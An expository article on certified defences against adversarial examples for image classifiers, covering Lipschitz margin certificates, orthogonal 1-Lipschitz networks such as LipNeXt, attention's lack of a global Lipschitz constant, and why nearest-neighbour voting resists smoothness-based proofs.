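# Why certified defences for neural networks rely on smoothness, and why nearest-neighbour voting breaks the assumption

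## What a certificate proves, and what "smooth" means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a different answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such inputs to Biggio and colleagues, who used them in 2013 to evade support vector machines and neural networks, and to Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found the same weakness in image classifiers and named it.

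Many defences have held only until someone built a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the classifier's answer. For neural networks, the proof nearly always relies on smoothness, meaning that some continuous quantity inside the network cannot change faster than a known rate. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored examples closest to the input and takes a majority vote of their labels, and the outcome can jump when the input changes only slightly. Researchers who study nearest neighbours have concluded that the neural-network proofs do not carry over directly. How far that is right depends on what a certificate proves and on which of at least three meanings of "smooth" in this literature is intended.

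### The robustness radius, from above and from below

Suppose a toy classifier labels numbers below 0.5 "cat" and all other numbers "dog". The input 0.2 is labelled "cat", and the nearest input labelled "dog" is 0.5, so the robustness radius at 0.2 is the distance between them, 0.3. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines the robustness radius of a classifier f at an input x as the smallest distance ‖x − x′‖ to any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).

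The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values of an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. A radius of 0.1 therefore gives a different guarantee in each norm.

Definitions also differ on what counts as a different answer. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance to the nearest input that gets anything but the true label, so a misclassified input has radius zero. Yang and colleagues' definition compares the classifier's answers only with each other, so a wrong answer can have a large radius.

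Computing the radius exactly is usually infeasible for a neural network, so researchers bound it from above and below. In the toy example, an attacker who tries 0.6 and sees "dog" has shown that the radius at 0.2 is at most 0.4. Someone who proves that every input within 0.25 of 0.2 still gets "cat" has shown that the radius is at least 0.25. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack as finding an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label, and verification as finding a lower bound. A failed attack proves nothing about the radius, because a better attack may succeed.

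A certificate is a computed radius around an input within which the model's answer provably does not change. The radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer. If 0.25 is a valid certificate, so is 0.01, which means a certificate can be sound but too small to be useful. A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong nearby.

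### One number for a whole classifier

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) observe in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that only a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere could have a minimum radius at every possible input, because inputs right next to the boundary between two classes have radii close to zero. They instead consider the share of inputs drawn from the data on which the classifier is both right and robust at a fixed radius. They add that nobody can measure this share directly without a way to certify lower bounds on the radius.

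Certified robust accuracy is the version that one can compute. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate of at least the fixed radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which calls it "verified robust accuracy", distinguishes it from the certified rate, the share of inputs with a certificate whether the answer is right or not. For one network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the certified rate at radius 0.141 was 46.12% and the certified robust accuracy was 35.95%. So for about a tenth of the test images, the certificate proved that a wrong answer would not change within that radius. These figures treat computer arithmetic as exact. Once the certifier allowed for rounding errors, certified robust accuracy was 27.52% at best.

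Attacks give the matching upper bound, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that no attack in a given set managed to flip. The true share lies between this figure and the certified one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give both figures for pairs of networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. One network, trained with certification in mind, classified 36.69% of images correctly under a strong suite of attacks, and a verifier could prove 35.84%, so the two bounds were less than one percentage point apart. The other network, trained on attacked images alone, did better under attack, at 41.99%, but its certified figure was about zero.

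The zero is a rough estimate, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to settle any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. Despite this result, the second network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it with existing tools. Brau and colleagues point out that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A classifier can also be certifiable without being robust. Their example is a linear classifier, where a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, which may be tiny. Likewise, if a proof technique does not apply to a nearest-neighbour classifier, the classifier's robustness remains an open question.

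### The answer jumps, but the scores need not

The toy classifier gives different answers for the inputs 0.499 and 0.501, which are only 0.002 apart. If a changed answer counts as a change of 1, the output has moved 500 times as far as the input. Closer pairs with different answers make this ratio larger, without limit.

The same happens to any classifier that takes continuously varying inputs and gives at least two different answers. On the straight line between two inputs with different answers, the answer has to switch somewhere, and there is no intermediate value for it to pass through. Every such classifier is therefore discontinuous, including neural network classifiers. Brau and colleagues say this and add that when people call a classifier "Lipschitz", they are describing its score function.

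A score function is a continuous function that gives each class a number, and the classifier picks the class with the highest number. Suppose the toy classifier gives "cat" the score 1 − x and "dog" the score x. As x rises from 0.499 to 0.501, the cat score falls from 0.501 to 0.499 and the dog score rises from 0.499 to 0.501. Both scores change gradually, but the classifier's answer jumps from "cat" to "dog" when x passes 0.5.

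A network's answer is a step function of its input, just as a nearest-neighbour answer is, so any advantage the network has must lie in the scores that determine its answer. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. At an input of 0.2 it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and it shrinks steadily to zero as the input approaches 0.5. Anyone who knows how fast the scores can change can turn a margin into a certificate, and this is the simplest of the neural-network proofs.

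### Three senses of "smooth"

The sense that most certificates use is a limit on slope. A function F is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

The smallest L that satisfies the inequality is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. Any larger L also satisfies it, so an overestimate gives certificates that are valid but smaller than necessary, while an underestimate can give false ones.

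"Smooth" can also mean differentiable, meaning that the function has a well-defined slope (for many variables, a gradient) at every point. In a third sense, a function is smooth if there is a limit on how fast its gradient can change, and so on how sharply the function can bend. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, build certificates on this limit and contrast them with earlier certificates that bound only the slope.

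Functions of one variable are enough to show how the senses of "smooth" differ. Two of the examples below, the ReLU and the sigmoid, are standard components of neural networks. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

| Function | Lipschitz | Differentiable everywhere | Slope changes at a bounded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, max(0, x) | Yes, constant 1 | No, the slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero | No |
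| Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | Yes, constant 1/4 | Yes | Yes, by at most about 0.1 per unit of x |
| Square, x² | No, the slope 2x grows without limit | Yes | Yes, by exactly 2 per unit of x |
| Step, 0 below zero and 1 from zero upward | No | No | No |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4 and notes that earlier work gave it as 1.

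The square function is differentiable and bends gently, but it has no Lipschitz constant, so the senses of "smooth" cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, with the exception of attention, the central mechanism in language models. Like the square function, attention multiplies parts of the input by one another, and its slope grows with the size of the input. The image classifiers in most of the certification literature do have a global limit on slope.

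The ReLU is a more relevant example of how the senses of "smooth" differ. The curvature bounds of Singla and Feizi cover networks with sigmoids but not networks with ReLUs, because the ReLU has a kink at zero. Certificates that need only a Lipschitz constant still apply to ReLU networks.

The step function has zero slope everywhere except at its jump, where the whole change in output happens. Luo and colleagues recall that the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function of ordinary real inputs is its largest gradient norm. Applying this rule to the step while ignoring the jump would give a constant of zero, which would wrongly imply that no change to the input can affect the output. A ReLU also has a point where it is not differentiable, but it is continuous there, so ignoring that point does not hide a change in output. A certificate therefore requires more than gradients that exist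 almost everywhere; the function must also have no jumps.

### Nearest neighbours, and the claim about them

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier stores training points x₁, …, xₙ with their labels y₁, …, yₙ. Given a new input, it finds the k closest stored points, usually by Euclidean distance, and predicts their most common label. With k = 1, the 1-NN rule, it predicts the label of the closest point.

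In 1-NN, each training point has a Voronoi cell, the region of inputs at least as close to it as to any other training point. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the classifier as returning the class of the point whose cell contains the input. Under the Euclidean distance, each cell is convex, and its walls are flat pieces of bisectors, the surfaces of points equally far from two training points. Neighbouring cells often have the same label, so an input can cross many walls without changing the answer. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels. For larger k, the corresponding regions are order-k cells, one for each set of k training points that can be the nearest k.

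A nearest-neighbour classifier's output is constant inside each cell and switches at some of the walls. These jumps are the basis for the claim that nearest-neighbour voting breaks the smoothness assumption. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the classifier a "non-continuous step function", very different from a neural network, and write that attack and verification methods for networks "cannot be directly applied" to it. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction between non-parametric methods, such as nearest neighbours and decision trees, and parametric ones such as neural networks, which "are based on continuous functions with gradients".

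The first statement correctly describes the classifier's answer, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because it is equally true of every network classifier. In the toy example, a 1-NN classifier stores two training points, 0 with the label "cat" and 1 with the label "dog". It gives the same answers as a classifier that picks the higher of two scores, 1 − x for "cat" and x for "dog" (with the tie at 0.5 going to "dog"), so both have the same robustness radius everywhere. If a proof works for one and not the other, it must rely on something that the scores provide and the vote does not. The vote looks unpromising for such a proof because the natural score for each class, its number of votes among the k neighbours, can only change in whole steps.

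The remark about gradients concerns a different sense of "smooth". Yang and colleagues use it to explain attacks. An attacker can use a gradient to choose which way to push the input, but a function that is flat inside each cell has a gradient of zero there, which gives no direction. This is a good reason for gradient-based attacks to fail on k-NN, but a much weaker reason for certificates to fail, because Lipschitz certificates don't need a derivative at every point.

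The word "directly" matters because the claim is only that proofs for nearest neighbours need a different starting point. In the same paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues compute the exact robustness radius of the 1-NN rule in polynomial time, a problem that is NP-hard for ReLU networks. One possible starting point is the distance from an input to a fixed training point. By the triangle inequality, this Euclidean distance cannot change by more than the input moves, even when the vote changes abruptly. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for learned distances to certify 1-NN and k-NN answers from the gaps between distances.

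For each family of certificates, we need to know which quantity must change slowly for the proof to hold, and whether k-NN has such a quantity.

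## Dividing the score margin by a Lipschitz constant

The neural network certificate that takes the least compute requires running the network once to get the margin, then dividing that margin by a number that depends on how fast the scores can change.

### From a margin to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores at an input x, L the Lipschitz constant of F in the Euclidean norm, and M the margin by which class c wins. Suppose a change δ to the input lets some rival class j tie with or overtake c. Let a be the fall in c's score and b the rise in j's score. The proof takes four steps.

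1. The gap between c and j was at least M and has closed, so a + b ≥ M.
2. Any two numbers satisfy a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²).
3. The scores of c and j are only two entries in the list, so √(a² + b²) is at most ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the distance that the whole list has moved.
4. By the definition of L, that distance is at most L‖δ‖.

Together these give M ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖. A change that alters the answer must therefore have a size of at least

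M / (√2 · L),

and any smaller change leaves the answer as it was. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the result in this form. The √2 allows for the worst case, in which the winner's score falls and the rival's score rises by the same amount. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the certificate is 0.354. With the same margin and L = 100, it is 0.0035.

The formula is exact for the toy classifier with scores 1 − x for "cat" and x for "dog". When the input moves by t, both scores move by t, so the list of scores moves by √2 · t and L is √2. At the input 0.2, the margin is 0.6, and 0.6/(√2 · √2) = 0.3, which is the true distance to the boundary. Luo et al. and Brau et al. also state the result for other norms, such as ℓ∞, where the divisor is 2L.

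A large margin does not guarantee a large certificate, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the certificate unchanged. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for ResNet-56, an ordinary image network. The margin is 10.2 at the photograph and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same photograph, a network designed to have L = 1 has a certificate of about 0.24.

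The proof applies to any classifier that picks the class with the highest score, as long as there is a known bound on how fast the scores change as the input changes. It doesn't use layers, weights or anything else specific to neural networks.

### Limiting the slope near one input

A year before the √2 version, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, published what they describe as the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. Their certificate is finer in two ways. It limits the slope of the difference between two scores, because the gap between them stays the same if both rise together. It also limits that slope only inside a ball around the input, since a steep stretch far away cannot affect a small change. For a ball of radius R, the certificate is the smaller of R and

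minⱼ [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / max_y ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖,

where j runs over the rival classes and y over the inputs in the ball. One then picks the R that gives the best result.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + δ. The gap between the two scores can shrink by at most the length of this line times the gap's steepest slope along it. The bound on the slope holds only inside the ball of radius R around x, so the certified radius cannot exceed R.

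Suppose the winning class leads its only rival by 0.5. Within 0.3 of the input, the gap changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, but somewhere farther away it changes by 50 per unit. A global limit of 50 gives a certified radius of 0.5/50 = 0.01. The local version with R = 0.3 gives the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5/2, which is 0.25.

Hein and Andriushchenko distrusted global constants because they expected an ideal robust classifier to have nearly flat scores across each class and sharp transitions between classes, and a global constant measures only the transitions. They compared global and local certificates on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the global certificate averaged 69% of the local one for a network without regularisation. On CIFAR-10 it was as low as 13%.

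But the local version takes a lot of computation. To limit the slope inside a ball, Hein and Andriushchenko had to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the number of steps grows rapidly with depth. They computed certificates only for networks with one hidden layer. Raghunathan and colleagues, who trained against a bound on the same gradient differences in 2018, also computed them only for one hidden layer. The theorem also requires scores with continuous gradients, so Hein and Andriushchenko replaced the ReLU with softplus, which rounds off the ReLU's corner.

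To make the certificates larger, they added a penalty to the training loss:

Ω = (1/nK²) Σᵢ Σₗ,ₘ ‖∇f_l(xᵢ) − ∇f_m(xᵢ)‖²,

where n is the number of training points and K the number of classes. The penalty discourages steep score differences at the training points themselves. It gives no guarantee about the space between them, so one still has to compute the certificate after training. On MNIST the penalised networks were more robust at similar or better accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees did not clearly improve. In a residual network with 32 layers, the penalty doubled or tripled the change that an attack needed, at a small cost in accuracy, but there was no certificate to match. Hein and Andriushchenko called tight lower bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

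They also certified a classifier that, like k-NN, stores its training points and measures distances to them. In a Gaussian kernel classifier, each stored point xᵣ adds a term to the score of class j:

αⱼᵣ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵣ‖²).

The weight αⱼᵣ is learned, and γ sets how quickly the point's influence fades with distance. Because the influence fades gradually, the scores have a gradient that one can bound over a ball. A k-NN vote instead drops a neighbour all at once when another point becomes closer. The certificates were valid but loose, because the bound treats each pair of training points separately and assumes the worst case for every pair. Still, a classifier that compares inputs with stored examples can have a margin certificate if its scores fade smoothly with distance.

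### Why an ordinary network gets a useless radius

A deep network is a chain of layers, and the product of the layers' constants is a valid L for the whole chain. For example, if one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 2 and the next by at most a factor of 3, the two together stretch them by at most a factor of 6. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Convolutions are also linear, so their constants are defined the same way. The ReLU's constant of 1 leaves the product unchanged.

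The product is easy to compute but usually far larger than the true constant, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is over a million and the true constant is still 1.

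Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each approximation shrinks the certificate for a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Multiplying the layer constants gave a certificate about 40 times smaller than the network's true global constant would have given. Using the constant near each input would have enlarged the certificate by only another 13%, leaving it 1.8 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. In all, the certificate from the product was about 82 times smaller than that change, and the product rule accounted for most of the difference. These figures are estimates because the "true" constants came from the steepest gradients the researchers could find. They still suggest that, for this network, how the constant was computed mattered much more than whether it was local or global.

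Better methods exist but do not scale. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, as ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*. LipSDP finds a tighter upper bound through semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. When ul Abdeen and colleagues built it into training, the computation required for that step grew with the cube of the number of neurons.

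Even a perfect estimate of the Lipschitz constant L would not give an ordinary network a large certificate. The ResNet-56's margin fell to zero within 0.07 of the photograph, so no valid certificate there could be larger than that. Brau and colleagues point out that, in general, a better estimate of L does not move the decision boundary away from the data, so that has to be done in training.

### Training for a margin that can be certified

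Tsuzuku and colleagues put the certificate inside the training loss, a procedure they call Lipschitz-margin training. The user chooses a target radius r. At each step, the program estimates the network's Lipschitz constant L and adds √2 · r · L to every score except that of the correct class. The loss is then low only if the correct class's score originally exceeded the others by enough to certify the radius r. Training can achieve this by raising the margin or by lowering L.

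Power iteration estimates L and takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. It passes a vector through each linear layer and measures how much the vector grows. Over many training steps, the vector turns towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The target radius r needs to be chosen with some care, because a very large r makes training favour a network that gives every input the same scores, which is perfectly robust but can't tell classes apart.

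Power iteration can also produce false certificates. It approaches the largest stretch from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit in which Tobler and colleagues found errors that an attacker could exploit in the published code for GloRo, a later method that trains for certified margins. In one demonstration, a model counted as certified at radius 1.58 on 98.42% of the MNIST test images, although adversarial examples within that radius were common. Methods that approach the stretch from above don't underestimate L when stopped early.

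### Networks with a constant of 1

Most recent work fixes L in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and the certificate is the margin divided by √2. Dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value achieves this, but it leaves the other singular values below 1. A signal that shrinks by 10% in each of 30 layers ends at about 4% of its original size, and the margin shrinks with it.

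Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input and keeps every distance exactly as it was, so a chain of them has a product of 1 and a true constant of 1. (Networks whose neurons compute distances can have a constant of 1 without orthogonal weights.)

The activation functions between the linear layers need similar care. The ReLU sends −1 and −2 to the same value, which loses the distance between them. GroupSort divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group, which rearranges the numbers without changing the size of the signal. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm. A later proof covers ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output.

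Keeping the weights orthogonal during training is the hard part. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the loss, such as ‖WᵀW − I‖², pulls each weight matrix W towards orthogonality but leaves it only close.
- A formula inside the network turns any free matrix into an orthogonal one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. The program has to apply the formula on every pass during training.
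- A modified optimiser starts from orthogonal weights and multiplies them by a small rotation at each step, so they remain orthogonal.

Convolutions complicate all three, and the code is easy to get wrong. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers whose tests uncovered critical errors in existing implementations.

Ordinary training doesn't reward a wide margin, so a 1-Lipschitz network trained that way would have certificates that are valid but close to zero. The usual remedy is a loss like that of Tsuzuku and colleagues, with L now fixed at 1. A refinement called EMMA adjusts the handicap for each image according to its closest rival class. BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, uses a loss that puts less weight on images whose margin is already wide, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

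### LipNeXt

The largest network of this kind, LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), has up to two billion parameters. Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million, and larger ones soon stopped improving.

LipNeXt drops convolutions. An image network has to combine information from neighbouring positions, and a convolution does so with a small grid of learned weights. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if its grid has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, divided equally between up, down, left and right, and leaves the rest in place. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

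Orthogonal matrices mix the channels before and after each shift. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The last step before classification replaces each channel with its Euclidean norm over all positions, and this step also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

The modified optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal. Each training step needs a matrix exponential, which is normally slow to compute, but large networks take such small steps that a few terms of its power series are enough. Small errors build up, so the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

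The table gives clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly) and certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii. All figures are percentages for networks trained without generated images. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Test set | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
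|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
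| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

These radii are small. When colour values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 36/255 allows a single value in the image to change by 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR photograph, each can change by about two thirds of a step.

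LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than BRONet in every comparison at about the same size, so its advantage does not come from size alone. On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. Generated training images helped, and a network of 512 million parameters trained with them reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii.

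For the full ImageNet collection, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii. The large gain is at radius 1, where their network has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. LiResNet, the previous Lipschitz model in their comparison, had 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy, but with only 51 million parameters. At radius 36/255, their network has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy. That certified accuracy is 3.6 points above BRONet's without generated images, but only half a point above the 40.7% that BRONet reached with them.

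No later Lipschitz network appears to have beaten these figures by October 2026. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches for changes measured by Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so whether its Lipschitz constant is really 1 depends on rounding throughout the process.

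### Lost accuracy and the gap to the true radius

Certified networks still make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. On ImageNet, the same LipNeXt design loses 16 percentage points of clean accuracy when Hu and colleagues train it for radius 1 instead of 36/255. AOL, an older network, shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. Its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 49.0%, the best among the networks trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

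Requiring a wide margin lowers accuracy because the scores must separate the classes well before the boundary. The limit on slope doesn't itself lower accuracy, since dividing all the scores of an L-Lipschitz classifier by L makes them 1-Lipschitz and leaves every answer the same. More data makes a wide margin somewhat easier to achieve. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. At that rate, large improvements need enormous data sets.

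The certificate can also be well below the true robustness radius. A two-class classifier can use a single score that is zero on the decision boundary. If the score is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value is at most the distance to the boundary and can serve as the certificate. It equals the distance only if it falls at the maximum rate of 1 all the way to the boundary. Some researchers train "signed distance classifiers", whose score has a slope of exactly 1 and so gives the distance.

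For other networks the gap remains, but a low estimate for a robust network can still exceed the exact radius for a fragile one. For the CIFAR-10 photograph that Brau and colleagues plot, the 1-Lipschitz network's certificate is 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet-56 changes its answer.

### Attention has no global constant

Hu and colleagues left out attention, the central part of transformers, because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant. An attention layer takes a list of tokens, such as words or image patches, and replaces each with a weighted average of them all. A function called softmax produces the weights by turning the dot products between tokens into positive numbers that add up to 1.

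Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this layer has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. The case where each token is a single number shows why. If token i is 0, all its dot products are 0, so its output is the plain average of the tokens. Moving it slightly away from 0 tilts the weights towards tokens on one side, and the output moves faster the more spread out the tokens are. With N tokens, the slope of the output is exactly

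a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N,

where a is a learned weight. Take a = 1 and the three tokens 0, s and −s. The slope is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and 6,667 when s = 100, and it keeps growing with s.

The cause is the multiplication of tokens by one another, first in the dot products and again in the average, not the softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives the softmax's Lipschitz constant as 1/2 and confirms that the measured slopes stay below this value in three sizes of vision transformer.

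Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs. Real inputs are bounded, so *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global constant is no great limitation in practice. But the constant on a bounded set depends on the range of the inputs, and in the example above it grows with the square of that range. The bound for a deep transformer multiplies the constants of its layers, so its certificates could be valid but too small to use.

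Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement that scores two tokens by minus the squared distance between them, after both have passed through the same weight matrix. It has a Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs. For N tokens, their bound on that constant in the Euclidean norm grows roughly as √N · log N, so cutting an image into four times as many patches more than doubles the bound. LipsFormer, a later design, replaces every component of the transformer with a Lipschitz substitute. Brau and colleagues consider such designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification, and they know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Attempts continue, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites a certifiably robust vision transformer called LipShiFT and another design with 1-Lipschitz attention.

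## Two defences of 2018 that bound derivatives during training

Two papers presented in 2018 bound derivatives during training. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) limits the slope of the scores and certifies individual inputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) limits how fast the slope can change and certifies an average over many inputs.

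### The steepest gradient in the ball

Raghunathan and colleagues consider an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε. Let f(x) be a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. It is negative when the correct class scores higher, and the attacker tries to make it positive.

If f is linear, the best attack moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises f. This raises f by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If f is curved, its slope varies along the way, so Raghunathan and colleagues follow the straight line from x to the altered input x̃, much as Hein and Andriushchenko did:

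f(x̃) ≤ f(x) + ε · max_y ‖∇f(y)‖₁,

where y runs over all inputs the attacker can reach and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute slopes. The maximum has to cover the whole ball. Some earlier defences flattened f only at the training points, which left it sharply curved right next to them.

The bound needs a gradient only almost everywhere, so it covers ReLU networks, but as with any limit on slope, f must not jump.

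### Relaxing the maximum

The maximum is intractable in general, but the gradient of a network with one hidden layer has a simple form. The network's score difference is f(x) = vᵀσ(Wx), where W holds the first layer's weights, σ is the activation function and v is the difference between two rows of second-layer weights. Its gradient is Wᵀ diag(v) σ′(Wx). Raghunathan and colleagues bound the size of this gradient in three steps.

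1. The input affects the gradient only through the activation slopes σ′(Wx), which lie between 0 and 1 for a ReLU. Replace them with a list s of free numbers between 0 and 1.
2. The sum of a vector's absolute entries equals its largest product with a list t of numbers between −1 and 1. The task is now to maximise tᵀWᵀ diag(v)s over s and t.
3. This resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about splitting a graph in two, and a well-known relaxation of MAXCUT carries over. Put 1, t and a rescaled s into one vector y. Then replace the matrix of products yyᵀ with any matrix P that has no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1.

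The last problem is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve. Each step enlarges the set of options, so the answer can be too high but never too low. The final bound is

f(x) + (ε/4) · max_P ⟨M, P⟩,

where M is a matrix of weight products and ⟨M, P⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If the bound is negative for every rival class, no attack of size ε can change the answer.

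The first step can lose accuracy. For example, the function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Only one ReLU is active at a time, but the relaxation lets both have slope 1 at once. It therefore gives a slope of 2, which halves the certificate.

The first step also removes the input from the problem, so one semidefinite program for each pair of classes covers every input and gives a global limit on slope. Although the argument starts from a ball around one input, the certificate is again a margin divided by a constant. This constant is smaller than the product of the layer norms, and the bound was tighter on all five networks that Raghunathan and colleagues compared.

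### Training through the dual

A natural next step is to add this constant to the training loss as a penalty, but solving a semidefinite program at every training step would take too long. Duality gives another way to write the same maximum:

max_P ⟨M, P⟩ = min_c [D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σⱼ max(cⱼ, 0)].

Here D is the number of rows of M, c is a list of D free numbers, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Any choice of c gives a valid upper bound, so training can adjust c and the weights together, and each step needs only leading eigenvectors. The certificate is also valid at every point in training, and solving the semidefinite program fully afterwards hardly improved the certificate.

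On MNIST, with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1 (with pixel values from 0 to 1), the trained network misclassified 4.2% of unaltered test images. A strong gradient-based attack raised the error to about 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%. A network of the same shape trained on attacked images had 11% error under the same attack, but its certified bound was far higher.

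Each certificate worked well only for networks trained against it. Kolter and Wong supplied a network of the same shape, trained against their linear programming bound. That bound limited the network's error to 26%, while the semidefinite bound limited it only to 93%. For Raghunathan and colleagues' network, the semidefinite bound was 35% and the linear programming bound was 99%.

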